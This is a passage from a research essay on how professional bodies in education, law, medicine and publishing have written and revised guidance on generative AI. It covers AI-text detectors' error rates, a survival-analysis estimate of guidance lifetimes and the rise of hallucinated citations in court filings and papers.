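UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, published its *Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research* in September 2023. The guidance is mainly for governments, and its best-known recommendation is a minimum age of 13 for using generative AI in the classroom. New York's moratorium ends at about the same age, since most of its eighth-graders are 13 or 14. In 2024 UNESCO added separate frameworks for what students and teachers should know about AI, which supplement the guidance rather than replace it.

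Australia's education ministers agreed on a national framework for schools in late 2023. It sets out six principles, including transparency, fairness and accountability, and lets states and schools decide which tools to allow. The ministers promised to review it every year, and the first review was in 2024. Because the framework is general, it can pass a yearly review with little rewriting, and the American Medical Association's older principles have lasted for the same reason.

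### The exam boards' three editions

The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ) represents the main British exam boards, including AQA, OCR and Pearson. Its AI guidance deals mostly with coursework, which students write with internet access and which counts towards qualifications such as GCSEs and A levels. A student who breaks the rules can lose the whole qualification.

The date of the first edition is uncertain. Later editions give it as 26 April 2023, but Booth reported that the exam boards published their guidance the day before the Department for Education's statement, which would make it 28 March. The first edition therefore lasted nine or ten months.

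Under the first edition of JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2023), using AI was likely to count as malpractice if it meant students had not independently shown their own attainment. JCQ then surveyed schools and colleges, receiving more than 1,500 responses. It said it had kept the resulting changes "to a minimum", but some were important. The February 2024 edition defines misuse as using AI without properly acknowledging it and submitting work that is not one's own. Students who acknowledge using AI get no credit for what it did, but are not necessarily punished.

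JCQ gave an example from A-level history in which a student relied solely on an AI tool to compare three sources, and acknowledged this. The assessor gave the coursework 20 marks, instead of the 22 to 24 it would otherwise have received, because the student had not met the criteria for comparing them.

The same edition let teachers use AI to help with marking if a person reviewed all the work and decided the mark. New York's schools do not allow AI grading at all.

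In 2023 JCQ wrote that supervised exams "will be unaffected" by AI because students would not be able to use it. A GCSE religious studies candidate then used AI in an exam, on a word processor that staff had failed to disconnect from the internet. JCQ published the case in February 2024 and changed "will" to "should". In April 2025 it added a warning about laptops.

The April 2025 edition of JCQ's guidance lists its own changes, which makes them easier to track than in most guidance. It adds tools that generate video, two more malpractice cases and further duties for schools. But its sample acknowledgement, which shows students how to cite an AI tool, still names "ChatGPT 3.5". JCQ has only changed the date beside it, from 25 January 2023 to the same day in 2024 and then 2025. OpenAI had replaced GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT in July 2024, so a student could not have followed the 2025 example exactly.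 This edition was still current in July 2026, after almost 15 months, about as long as the previous one lasted.

### Why rules could not rest on AI detectors

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, companies began offering teachers software to identify AI writing. Reliable detectors would have let schools keep their assessments and enforce a ban, but these made mistakes, as Klein warned in *Can Digital Tools Detect ChatGPT-Inspired Cheating?* (January 2023).

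Most early detectors relied on language models' tendency to choose likely words. The detector uses its own language model to estimate how probable each word is, given the words before it. It can then combine the probabilities into a score called perplexity, which for a text of *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Text with a low score is predictable, so the detector treats it as probably written by AI.

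The method assumes that people write less predictably than machines. This is often true on average, but the method can still miss AI text or flag human text. Students can edit a chatbot's essay or ask for more unusual wording, and JCQ warns that edited text gets lower AI scores. People can also write predictably, especially if they have a limited vocabulary.

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the error rate fell to about 12%.

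Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023) tested 14 AI detection tools, including Turnitin's, in *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text*. None reached 80% accuracy, and most errors were AI text classified as human.

OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 that, by the company's figures, correctly identified 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. At those rates, if a chatbot wrote 200 out of 1,000 essays, the tool would flag 52 of them along with 72 essays by honest students, so more than half of the flagged essays would be human-written. OpenAI withdrew the tool on 20 July 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy", according to a notice quoted in *Academic writing has completely changed* (Hotson, 2023).

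Some institutions then stopped using detectors. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, and calculated that the 1% false-positive rate Turnitin claimed would have meant about 750 of them were wrongly flagged. Hanover Research's *Assessment and Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (2024) advised universities not to rely on detectors, partly because using them could make classrooms adversarial.

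JCQ kept AI detectors but gave them a smaller role. Its guidance says their results can be part of the evidence, but teachers are best placed to judge because they know their students. In 2024 it said schools "should" consider all the available information about a suspected case, and in 2025 it changed this to "must". It also acknowledges that a student's command of English can affect a detector's accuracy, but does not mention that weaker writers are the ones at risk.

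JCQ's suggestion to use more than one detector for additional evidence is doubtful. Two detectors that both measure predictability will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. In the study by Liang and colleagues, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays.

In the religious studies case, the candidate denied using AI, and a detector's high score contributed to the loss of marks, first on one paper and then on others. But the examiner had already noticed American spellings and unusually sophisticated language, the school thought the results did not match the candidate's earlier work, and the computer had internet access. A detector score alone would have been much weaker grounds for the penalty.

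All these error rates come from 2023. Both the detectors and the models have changed since, so the figures do not show how accurate detectors are now. If a rule relies on a detector, the detector needs retesting whenever it or the models change, and few schools can do that themselves.

### One university's syllabi

Published rules do not show what teachers choose to allow. Some of the best evidence on this comes from *From Caution to Adoption* (Sabourin, 2026), a study of St. John Fisher University in New York State, where Sabourin is assistant vice president for digital learning. The university requires every syllabus to state a position on generative AI. Coders checked more than 3,300 syllabi from five consecutive semesters to see which of the university's standard categories each one used.

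The university's policy changed every summer. In 2023–24 teachers chose whether to prohibit, permit or require AI for a whole course. From autumn 2024 they could set different rules for different assignments. The university also told all students that they could use AI for certain purposes, such as brainstorming and private study, because it had concluded that it could not fully prohibit use. In 2025 it added an explanation of why it encourages thoughtful use of AI.

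| Syllabi | Fall 2023 | Spring 2024 | Fall 2024 | Spring 2025 | Fall 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted | 550 | 308 | 804 | 815 | 866 |
| AI prohibited throughout | 315 (57%) | 160 (52%) | 262 (33%) | 276 (34%) | 189 (22%) |
| AI prohibited for some work only | Not an option | Not an option | 166 (21%) | 145 (18%) | 313 (36%) |
| AI required for some or all work | 14 (3%) | 9 (3%) | 39 (5%) | 34 (4%) | 79 (9%) |

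The percentages here follow from the counts and sometimes differ by a point from those that Sabourin prints.

Sabourin interprets the fall in complete bans as a cultural shift, but part of the fall probably comes from the change in the form. The share of complete bans dropped by 19 points between spring and autumn 2024, just as teachers gained the option of banning AI for particular assignments. The drop from 34% to 22% between spring and autumn 2025 is better evidence of a cultural shift, because the options stayed the same. Teachers still prohibited AI, but more selectively. In autumn 2025, 58% of syllabi prohibited it for at least some work, slightly more than in 2023.

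Sabourin also reports that the number of courses requiring AI increased more than fivefold. However, the later count included more syllabi, and the share requiring AI rose from under 3% to 9%. The study covers one small private university, and a syllabus records what a teacher permits, not what students do. Still, it suggests that a policy that allows choice can accommodate changes of opinion without being replaced.

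### From policing AI to redesigning assessment

The AI Assessment Scale builds in a similar choice. Perkins, Furze, Roe and MacVaugh published it in 2024 to help teachers tell students how much AI they could use on each task. It had five levels:

1. no AI
2. AI for ideas and structure
3. AI for editing
4. AI to complete parts of the task, which the student then evaluates
5. full use of AI

Three of the scale's four creators published a revision, *The AI Assessment Scale Revisited*, by the end of the same year. It responded to feedback from schools and universities that had adopted the scale, and to the rapid improvement of the models. It replaced the original traffic-light colours, which implied that some levels were better than others, with neutral ones. The levels became "No AI", "AI Planning", "AI Collaboration", "Full AI" and "AI Exploration". The revision dropped the separate level for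 editing, which would have been hard to apply anyway because a model asked to polish a paragraph can easily rewrite its argument.

The most practical change was to the first level, "No AI", which students now complete in a controlled environment. Under the original version, a teacher could label a take-home essay "no AI" but would then have needed a way to catch students who used it. Under the revised scale, teachers who want work done without AI have to supervise it, so they have little need for a detector.

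Since its first edition, JCQ's guidance has recommended that teachers have students do some of their coursework in class, look at drafts along the way, or ask students to talk about their finished work. These methods test whether the student understands the subject and would work whichever AI model the student used. JCQ also recommends topical assignments, on the grounds that models trained on older data will know less about recent events. Topical assignments worked better before chatbots could search the web.

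The chief of Ofqual, England's exams regulator, said in July 2026 that proposals for written coursework would face "far more scrutiny" when GCSEs and A levels are reformed (Dyson, 2026, *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*). Less coursework would make cheating with AI harder, but JCQ argues that coursework lets students demonstrate skills that exams cannot assess. The existing rules still apply to current coursework. In November the regulator's chief warned that students who use AI without disclosing it could lose an entire qualification, according to Tes' *Ofqual* (2026).

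## How long has a version of the guidance lasted?

The median lifetime of a version of professional guidance on generative AI is about 16 months, based on 34 versions issued by 16 bodies in publishing, law, medicine and education. This estimate is rough, and other reasonable ways of counting give 14 to 24 months. Much of the uncertainty comes from the 15 versions that had not yet ended, because nobody knows how long they will last.

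### Versions that have not ended

The 19 versions that issuers have already replaced had a median lifetime of 10 months. That figure probably understates how long guidance lasts, because it leaves out every text that has lasted well, such as the Florida Bar's Opinion 24-1, which has been in force for almost three years. All of this guidance is less than four years old, so the versions that have already ended are likely to be the short-lived ones.

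Zheng, Cui and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of the Status of Chinese clinical practice guidelines development*, collected 143 guidelines from 1997 to 2007 and found that only 11 had ever been updated, at an average interval of 5.2 years. That average is a misleading estimate of how long a Chinese guideline normally lasts because it excludes the other 132. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged part of the problem, noting that guidelines written after 2004 had had less time to be updated.

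Treating current versions as if they ended today would also make lifetimes look too short. New York's guidelines for lawyers, for example, are about a month old and will probably remain current for longer than that.

Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods that medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) calls these patients "censored", meaning that researchers know only the minimum time they survived. For guidance, replacement by a new version corresponds to death, and a version still in force is censored at its present age.

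### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

The usual method is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. Applied to guidance, it works like this:

1. Record each version's age when its issuer replaced it, or its age when somebody last found it in force.
2. List in order the ages at which any version ended.
3. At each of those ages, count the versions that had lasted that long (*n*) and the ones that ended then (*d*). The share that survived is 1 − *d*/*n*.
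4. Multiply these shares together, from the youngest age upwards.

The result is the estimated probability *S*(*t*) that a version lasts longer than *t* months:

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × … for every age up to *t* at which a version ended.

The median is the first age at which *S*(*t*) falls to one half or below. A censored version counts in *n* up to its last known age and then drops out. This uses what is known about the version without requiring a guess about when it will end.

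### The versions

The table below gives the month each version began and, in brackets, its lifetime in months. A plus sign marks a censored version.

| Body | Replaced versions | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| *Science* | January 2023 (10) | Start date unclear |
| JAMA Network | January 2023 (7), August 2023 (7), March 2024 (29) | August 2026 (4+) |
| ICMJE | May 2023 (8), January 2024 (24) | January 2026 (11+) |
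| Judiciary of England and Wales | December 2023 (16), April 2025 (6) | October 2025 (12+) |
| Bar Council | January 2024 (22) | November 2025 (13+) |
| State Bar of California | November 2023 (30) | May 2026 (7+) |
| Florida Bar | None | January 2024 (35+) |
| New York State Bar Association | April 2024 (30) | October 2026 (2+) |
| American Bar Association | None | July 2024 (29+) |
| American Medical Association | None | November 2023 (37+) |
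| Federation of State Medical Boards | None | April 2024 (32+) |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | None | September 2025 (15+) |
| NHS England, on AI scribes | April 2025 (9), January 2026 (6) | July 2026 (5+) |
| Department for Education, England | March 2023 (7), October 2023 (15) | January 2025 (23+) |
| New York City schools | December 2022 (5), March 2026 (6) | September 2026 (3+) |
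| JCQ | April 2023 (10), February 2024 (14) | April 2025 (15+) |

Lifetimes are counted from calendar month to calendar month, so each may be off by a few weeks. Most censored versions are counted up to December 2026, but JCQ's is counted only to July and the judiciary's to October, the last months in which they were known to be current.

For these numbers, an edition counts as a new version only if it changed what the body tells people about AI. The ICMJE's January 2025 edition and the Department for Education's small updates of June and August 2025 don't count. A supplement doesn't end the text it supplements, so the American Medical Association's 2023 principles count as still current. The New York City schools had no citywide guidance between lifting their ban in May 2023 and March 2026, so that period is left out. *Science* has replaced its November 2023 policy, but the policy is left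 out because the replacement date is unknown.

The table also leaves out the World Health Organization and UNESCO, which write mainly for governments, and the Associated Press and the BBC, whose revisions are too hard to date.

Even well-documented guidance can have uncertain dates. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2023) on 12 December 2023 and replaced it on 14 April 2025 (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025). A Courts and Tribunals Judiciary file of the third version is dated 8 October 2025, but the copy in EIN's *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence*, an article on an immigration-law site, is dated 31 October. The second version therefore lasted either 177 or 200 days. A year later, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence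 (AI)* still gave October 2025 as the latest update.

### Working through the numbers

| Age in months | Versions that had lasted this long (*n*) | Replaced at this age (*d*) | Estimated share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 1 | 97% |
| 6 | 29 | 3 | 87% |
| 7 | 26 | 3 | 77% |
| 8 | 22 | 1 | 73% |
| 9 | 21 | 1 | 70% |
| 10 | 20 | 2 | 63% |
| 14 | 15 | 1 | 59% |
| 15 | 14 | 1 | 54% |
| 16 | 11 | 1 | 49% |
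| 22 | 10 | 1 | 45% |
| 24 | 8 | 1 | 39% |
| 29 | 7 | 1 | 33% |
| 30 | 5 | 2 | 20% |

The first row has 31 versions instead of 34 because three current versions are less than five months old. New York City's ban on ChatGPT ended at five months, leaving 30 of the 31, or 97%. NHS England's current guidance is only five months old, so it can't be counted at six months, which leaves 29 versions. Three of those ended at six months, and multiplying the share that remained, 26/29, by 97% gives 87%.

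The estimate falls just below one half, to 49.5% before rounding, at 16 months, when the judiciary replaced its first guidance. If it had stayed slightly above 50%, the median would have been 22 months, the next age at which a version ended.

By the same estimate, more than one in ten versions had been replaced within six months, and about three in ten within nine months.

### Differences between professions

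| Profession | Versions | Replaced | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals | 8 | 6 | 10 months |
| Law | 11 | 5 | 30 months |
| Medicine | 6 | 2 | Not reached |
| Education | 9 | 6 | 10 months |
| All | 34 | 19 | 16 months |

Legal guidance seems to have lasted about three times as long as journals' rules, but the legal median depends on very few versions. Only three were left in the calculation at 30 months, and two of them, from California and New York, ended then. The judiciary's first two versions, also counted here as legal guidance, lasted 16 and 6 months.

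Medicine has no median because the estimate never falls to one half. Only NHS England has replaced any versions, so a single figure for medicine would hide the difference between it and the other medical bodies.

The median time a version lasted also depends on which professions are included, falling from 24 months for journals and law alone to 16 when medicine and education are added. Education accounts for the drop, since six of its nine versions ended within 15 months.

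### How far to trust the median

The sample is the weakest part of the estimate. The 16 bodies are mostly large English-speaking organisations that publish dated versions, not a random sample of all those that have issued guidance. The median is probably too short, because bodies that revise often also tend to attract news coverage, while a small association that posted one page in 2023 and never revised it is easy to miss. Some omissions have the opposite effect. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports an update for Canada's federal judges in October 2026, which would have added another replaced version.

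There are also few cases, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the median is wide, from about 10 to 30 months. Even that is too narrow, because it assumes the versions are independent. JAMA Network's four policies all come from the same editors, who may revise more readily than others. If we count only each body's first text, 16 versions remain, 11 of them replaced, and the median is still 16 months.

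The median time a version lasted depends on which revisions are counted. Counting every dated edition, including small updates, brings it down to 14 months. Leaving out two minor revisions, the Bar Council's and the judiciary's of October 2025, raises it to 24 months. The Bar Council's revision made little difference in practice, and the judiciary's removed a section on Microsoft's Copilot Chat but otherwise kept the same headings.

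It is safer to leave the eight European newsroom policies from spring 2023 out of the main estimate, because the researchers recorded only the latest version of each. Versions that newsrooms had already replaced could not appear on their list, so the listed versions were bound to look durable. Adding them as censored versions aged 18 to 20 months also gives a median of 24 months.

The last difficulty is that the calculation can't separate guidance that lasts because it was well drafted from guidance that its publisher has neglected. Standard survival analysis assumes that censored cases are as likely to have the event later as the cases still under observation, and Clark and colleagues warn that the methods are not valid otherwise. Most versions here are censored only because the count stopped in December 2026, which is usually harmless. But the three oldest current texts, from the American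 Medical Association, the Florida Bar and the Federation of State Medical Boards, are all more than 30 months old, the age at which the last replacements in the table happened. The Florida Bar has a supplement in draft, so it is clearly still working on its guidance, but a body that had stopped reviewing its guidance would produce the same long lifetime.

### Clinical guidelines as a benchmark

For more than 20 years, medical researchers have been measuring how long clinical guidelines for treating particular conditions last. Most of these guidelines have lasted much longer than guidance on AI, but some of the studies measured something different.

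Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues (2001), in *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines*, assessed 17 guidelines from this US government agency (AHRQ). They wrote to the 170 experts who had sat on the original panels, of whom 71% replied, and searched for newer evidence only in guidelines, editorials and reviews (AHRQ, 2002). Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, and three were still valid. The team could reach no conclusion about the last. They estimated that a tenth of the guidelines were out of date after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 6.6), and recommended reassessing guidelines every three years.

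A Spanish team studied how long individual recommendations stayed valid, using a plan that Martínez García, Sanabria and colleagues (2013) published as *Strategies to assess the validity of recommendations*. The team measured each recommendation's life from the start of the original literature search to the publication of the first study important enough to trigger a possible update. It estimated that, of 113 recommendations from four guidelines, 92% were still valid after one year, 81% after three and 78% after four. Fewer than half expired during the study, so the team could not report a median lifespan.

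That work took 43 people about 1,170 hours and involved more than 39,000 references, but the experts and the methods specialist still agreed poorly about which studies were important enough. Anyone trying to establish when AI guidance became obsolete would face similar disagreements and would have no database of trials to search.

The research that guidelines draw on goes out of date at a similar pace. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date*, Shojania and colleagues studied 100 reviews and found that their conclusions changed after a median of 5.5 years, though important new evidence appeared within two years for 23% of them.

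COVID-19 guidelines are a closer comparison, because knowledge about the disease was also changing fast. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,182 recommendations in 26 guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England. NICE staff searched for new evidence every week and checked relevant trials every month. The median lifetime of a recommendation, estimated with the Kaplan–Meier method, was 739 days, or about two years. An earlier study of NICE's ordinary guidelines found a median of 60 months.

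Recommendations about drugs lasted a median of 335 days, less than half the 775 days for other treatments. Recommendations based on quantitative studies lasted 321 days, compared with 739 for those based on a committee's consensus. A recommendation changed sooner the more it depended on ongoing research.

The median lifetime of 739 days may measure ageing less well than it appears to. McFarlane and colleagues counted a withdrawal as the end of a recommendation's life, and their study covered only 30 months. Many lifetimes fall between 739 and 795 days, which suggests NICE withdrew large groups of early-pandemic recommendations at about the same time. Advice on organising services made up more than half of the sample and often ended this way. If NICE did withdraw recommendations in groups, the median partly reflects when the emergency wound down.

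Measured lifetimes also depend on whether the unit is a whole document or a single recommendation. NICE can revise one recommendation and leave the rest alone, whereas a bar association usually reissues the whole document. If a document contained ten independent recommendations, each with a 2% chance of changing in a given month, the document would have about an 18% chance of changing that month, so it should have a shorter life than a typical recommendation inside it. This may account for the entire gap between 16 months for AI guidance and two years for COVID-19 recommendations, so there is no good evidence that AI guidance has aged faster than advice on COVID-19. The much longer lifetimes of ordinary clinical guidelines are harder to explain this way, because Shekelle and colleagues also used whole documents.

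### Guidance is often obsolete before anyone replaces it

The American and Spanish researchers estimated when a guideline stopped being valid, whereas the 16-month figure is the time between revisions. A guideline can be obsolete for years before its issuer revises it, so revision intervals tend to make guidance look more durable than it was.

When events make a revision necessary, the interval consists of the time for which the text was sound and the response lag, which is the time the issuer then took to revise it. The California guidance lasted 30 months, but after 21 months the state's Supreme Court asked the bar to look at AI agents. By that measure, the text was sound for at most 21 months. Mohebbi and Brewer brought the replacement to the trustees on 14 May 2026, 265 days after the court's letter of 22 August 2025.

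Few other triggers have a clear date, but some can be matched with a response:

| Trigger | Response | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Court's letter to the State Bar of California, August 2025 | New practical guidance, May 2026 | 265 days |
| The same letter | Comments on the conduct rules | Still in draft after 15 months |
| NHS England opens its register of AI scribes, 16 January 2026 | Second version of its guidance, January 2026 | About two weeks at most |
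| MHRA decides which scribes are medical devices, 29 July 2026 | Third version of the guidance, same day | None |
| Google renames Bard, February 2024 | Department for Education updates the name, January 2025 | 11 months |
| OpenAI replaces GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT, July 2024 | JCQ's sample acknowledgement | Not updated by July 2026, after 24 months |

Some of these lags were more serious than others. The wrong name for a Google chatbot probably didn't change what any teacher did, while California lawyers had no specific advice on agents throughout the bar's lag. The short NHS lags are unusual because NHS England ran the register itself and had coordinated with the device regulator.

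NICE took an average of 29 days to update a COVID-19 recommendation after a trigger, about a ninth of the time California took. McFarlane and colleagues credit this partly to NICE's standing panel of experts and its reuse of data from other organisations, whereas the California committee had to reconvene a working group. The comparison may slightly overstate NICE's speed, because the researchers describe the starting point in some places as the trigger and in others as the decision to update, which would leave out the time spent deciding.

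California's 265-day lag also depends on the starting point. Measured from when agents went on sale, it would be over a year. Most bodies received no dated letter, so their lag can only be measured from the technology's release. By that measure, the American Bar Association's lag on agents has not ended.

Sometimes a body revises guidance that is still mostly sound, as the Bar Council did, so the time between versions is shorter than the time the guidance would have stayed useful.

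Guidance can go a long time without revision even when its publisher promises to update it. The first version of the State Bar of California's "living document" lasted 30 months, and no replaced version in the table lasted longer.

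## What has set off revisions?

Professional bodies do not always explain why they have replaced their guidance, but many at least hint at the reason. Only four of the 19 replacements used to calculate the 16-month median clearly fit one of the obvious reasons: a new capability, an embarrassing incident, a rule that nobody followed, an order from a higher authority or a scheduled review.

| Reason the issuer gave | Number | Revisions |
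|---|---|---|
| New capability or product | 1 | Bar Council, November 2025 |
| Incident | 1 | JAMA Network, August 2026 |
| Rule not followed | 0 | |
| Higher authority | 2 | State Bar of California, May 2026; NHS England, July 2026 |
| Scheduled review | 0 | |
| Change of opinion or practice | 4 | *Science*, November 2023; ICMJE, January 2026; New York City schools, May 2023 and September 2026 |
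| Feedback or a new scheme | 2 | JCQ, February 2024; NHS England, January 2026 |
| Unclear | 9 | JAMA Network, August 2023 and March 2024; ICMJE, January 2024; judiciary, April and October 2025; New York State Bar Association, October 2026; Department for Education, October 2023 and January 2025; JCQ, April 2025 |

Some of these entries are debatable. New York City's September 2026 ban came with a new mayor, so it could count as an order from above. NHS England coordinated its July revision with the device regulator, so "order" may be too strong a word for it.

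Many revisions also had more than one cause. California's bar acted after a letter from the state's Supreme Court, but the court wrote partly because AI agents had come onto the market. If every cause is counted, incidents appear in at least four revisions: JAMA Network's ban on AI references, the Bar Council's update, which added court cases, and both of JCQ's new editions, which included malpractice cases. New tools appear in at least three, including JCQ's 2025 edition, which also added video generators.

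The reasons professional bodies give for revising their guidance may not be the real ones, because it is easier to announce that technology has moved on than to admit that members ignored a rule. The two clearest admissions that people were not following the rules come from outside the 19. St. John Fisher University let students use AI for some purposes after concluding that it could not ban it completely, and the WHO linked its new staff rules to a rise in the use of unvetted tools. Both were writing for their own students or staff, whose behaviour they could see.

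The count of zero for scheduled reviews is probably too low as well. The Associated Press says it updates its guidelines every six months, but its revisions were too hard to date to be among the 19. Still, *From policing authors to stewarding science* (Abulibdeh, Arslan and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical journals' policies, similarly describes journals as having historically reacted to problems instead of anticipating them.

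### Invented cases in court

The best-documented incidents are court filings that cite cases a chatbot made up. The most famous is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, they stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions. The lawyers also had to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

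In the sanctions opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not "inherently improper" and that "existing rules impose a gatekeeping role on attorneys". On that view, the case was no reason to write a new rule.

The programmer Simon Willison suspected at the time that the story would spread far enough to "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025), he called this assumption naive.

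By then England had a prominent case of its own, *Ayinde*, over five fabricated citations. Mr Justice Ritchie heard the dispute about them on 3 April 2025 and handed down the written judgment, *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey* (Ritchie, 2025), on 30 April. Two senior judges then considered the case together with another, *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (High Court, 2025), and ruled on 6 June. According to the law report, ICLR's *R (Ayinde) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2025), they used the ruling to give guidance on lawyers' duties when they research with AI and on the courts' powers when lawyers breach them. The Bar Standards Board later cited the judgment as a reason for its own guidance.

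Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem for courts. It has grown quickly:

| Date | Decisions in the database |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The two 2025 figures come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the latest figure comes from an ABA Journal interview, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

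Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and makes a few exceptions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. The total therefore leaves out fake citations that no judge noticed or wrote about. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

Most of the people involved in the decisions were representing themselves. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that a little over 800 of the decisions, roughly a third, concern licensed lawyers. These are the ones that matter for professional guidance, because a bar association's rules don't apply to people who represent themselves.

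The number of cases may now be falling. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. The fourth quarter had 117 up to 23 November, and at that pace would end at about 200. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

The fall is probably smaller than it looks. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026, but the database listed only 690 in mid-December 2025. Charlotin must have found most of the other 250 or so later. If he keeps finding older decisions, the totals for recent quarters will rise. Courts also take time to rule on a filing, so even a complete count would reflect what lawyers were doing some months earlier.

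Lawyers would still need to check a model's work even if it invented fewer cases. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes rely on decisions courts have set aside, or concede points the client did not need to give up. Searching for the case name would not catch either mistake.

New cases were still appearing in Britain in late 2026. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counted 100 confirmed or suspected cases by October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 affected cases in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. The Bureau's count includes problems other than fake citations, such as a case in which a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot for the most tear-jerking victim statement it could write.

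A senior crown prosecutor also cited a nonexistent case in the High Court. The Guardian, quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. A duty to verify therefore has to cover search results too.

### What bars and journals did about it

On 19 March 2026 the State Bar of California's ethics committee sent lawyers its *COPRAC Advisory Regarding Artificial Intelligence (AI) Hallucinations* (2026). The committee says it is continuing to provide guidance because of "increased usage" of AI in the profession. It also notes that courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing fabricated authorities, and that not knowing about the risk is no excuse. Lawyers must independently verify AI-assisted work before relying on it.

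California's 2023 guidance already told lawyers to review AI output. The main effect of the fabricated cases there has been to move that duty into more binding texts, including a statute. Florida has put a similar duty into its court rules. Such incidents tend to lead professional bodies to repeat or strengthen a rule, because the rule was sound and the lawyers had broken it.

Scientific publishers have gone further, perhaps because the problem there is much larger. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against scholarly databases. Some references failed to match even before ChatGPT, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the study treated only the increase over that earlier failure rate as hallucinated. It estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 across four collections of papers, assuming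 that the trend up to August continued.

Existing checks caught few of the nonexistent references. About 79% of those in papers submitted to arXiv, a large repository of preprints, got past its moderators. When the researchers traced 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, 85% of the hallucinated references were still there.

A separate audit, published in The Lancet, found fabricated references in about one biomedical paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, compare the two studies and note that neither proves that AI wrote any particular reference. Paper mills, which sell fake research, are another possible source. The Lancet data end in February 2026, before most of the apparent fall in court cases, so they can't show whether invented references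 in science have peaked since.

arXiv responded in May 2026 by announcing a one-year ban for scientists whose papers contain hallucinated references or other obvious AI content, as Semafor reported in *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026). The organisers of a major language-processing conference, ACL, found nonexistent references in more than 100 papers that they had already accepted for 2026. JAMA Network's ban on AI-generated references followed in August.

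Rules like these are easier to enforce than rules about AI-written text, because a cited paper either exists or does not. But a person still has to check the references. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. The most sensitive tool flagged 32 of the 33, but it also wrongly flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones.

### Disclosure rules and what authors do

Nobody in the table of revisions gave non-compliance as a reason, but researchers have collected more evidence of it than of anything else. The largest study is *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), which appeared in PNAS on 24 February 2026, according to Price (2026).

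Two Peking University researchers, He and Bu, studied 5,114 journals from the top quarter of a citation ranking and 5,235,012 papers that those journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025 they collected the journals' rules on AI writing. About 70% had a policy, with 3,556 requiring disclosure, 27 banning AI and 2 allowing it without mandatory disclosure. The researchers found no policy for the other 1,529. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

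The researchers could not tell which individual papers AI had helped to write. Instead they estimated a share for each group of papers from the wording of the abstracts, using a method that Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*. The method treats the frequency of each word as a mixture:

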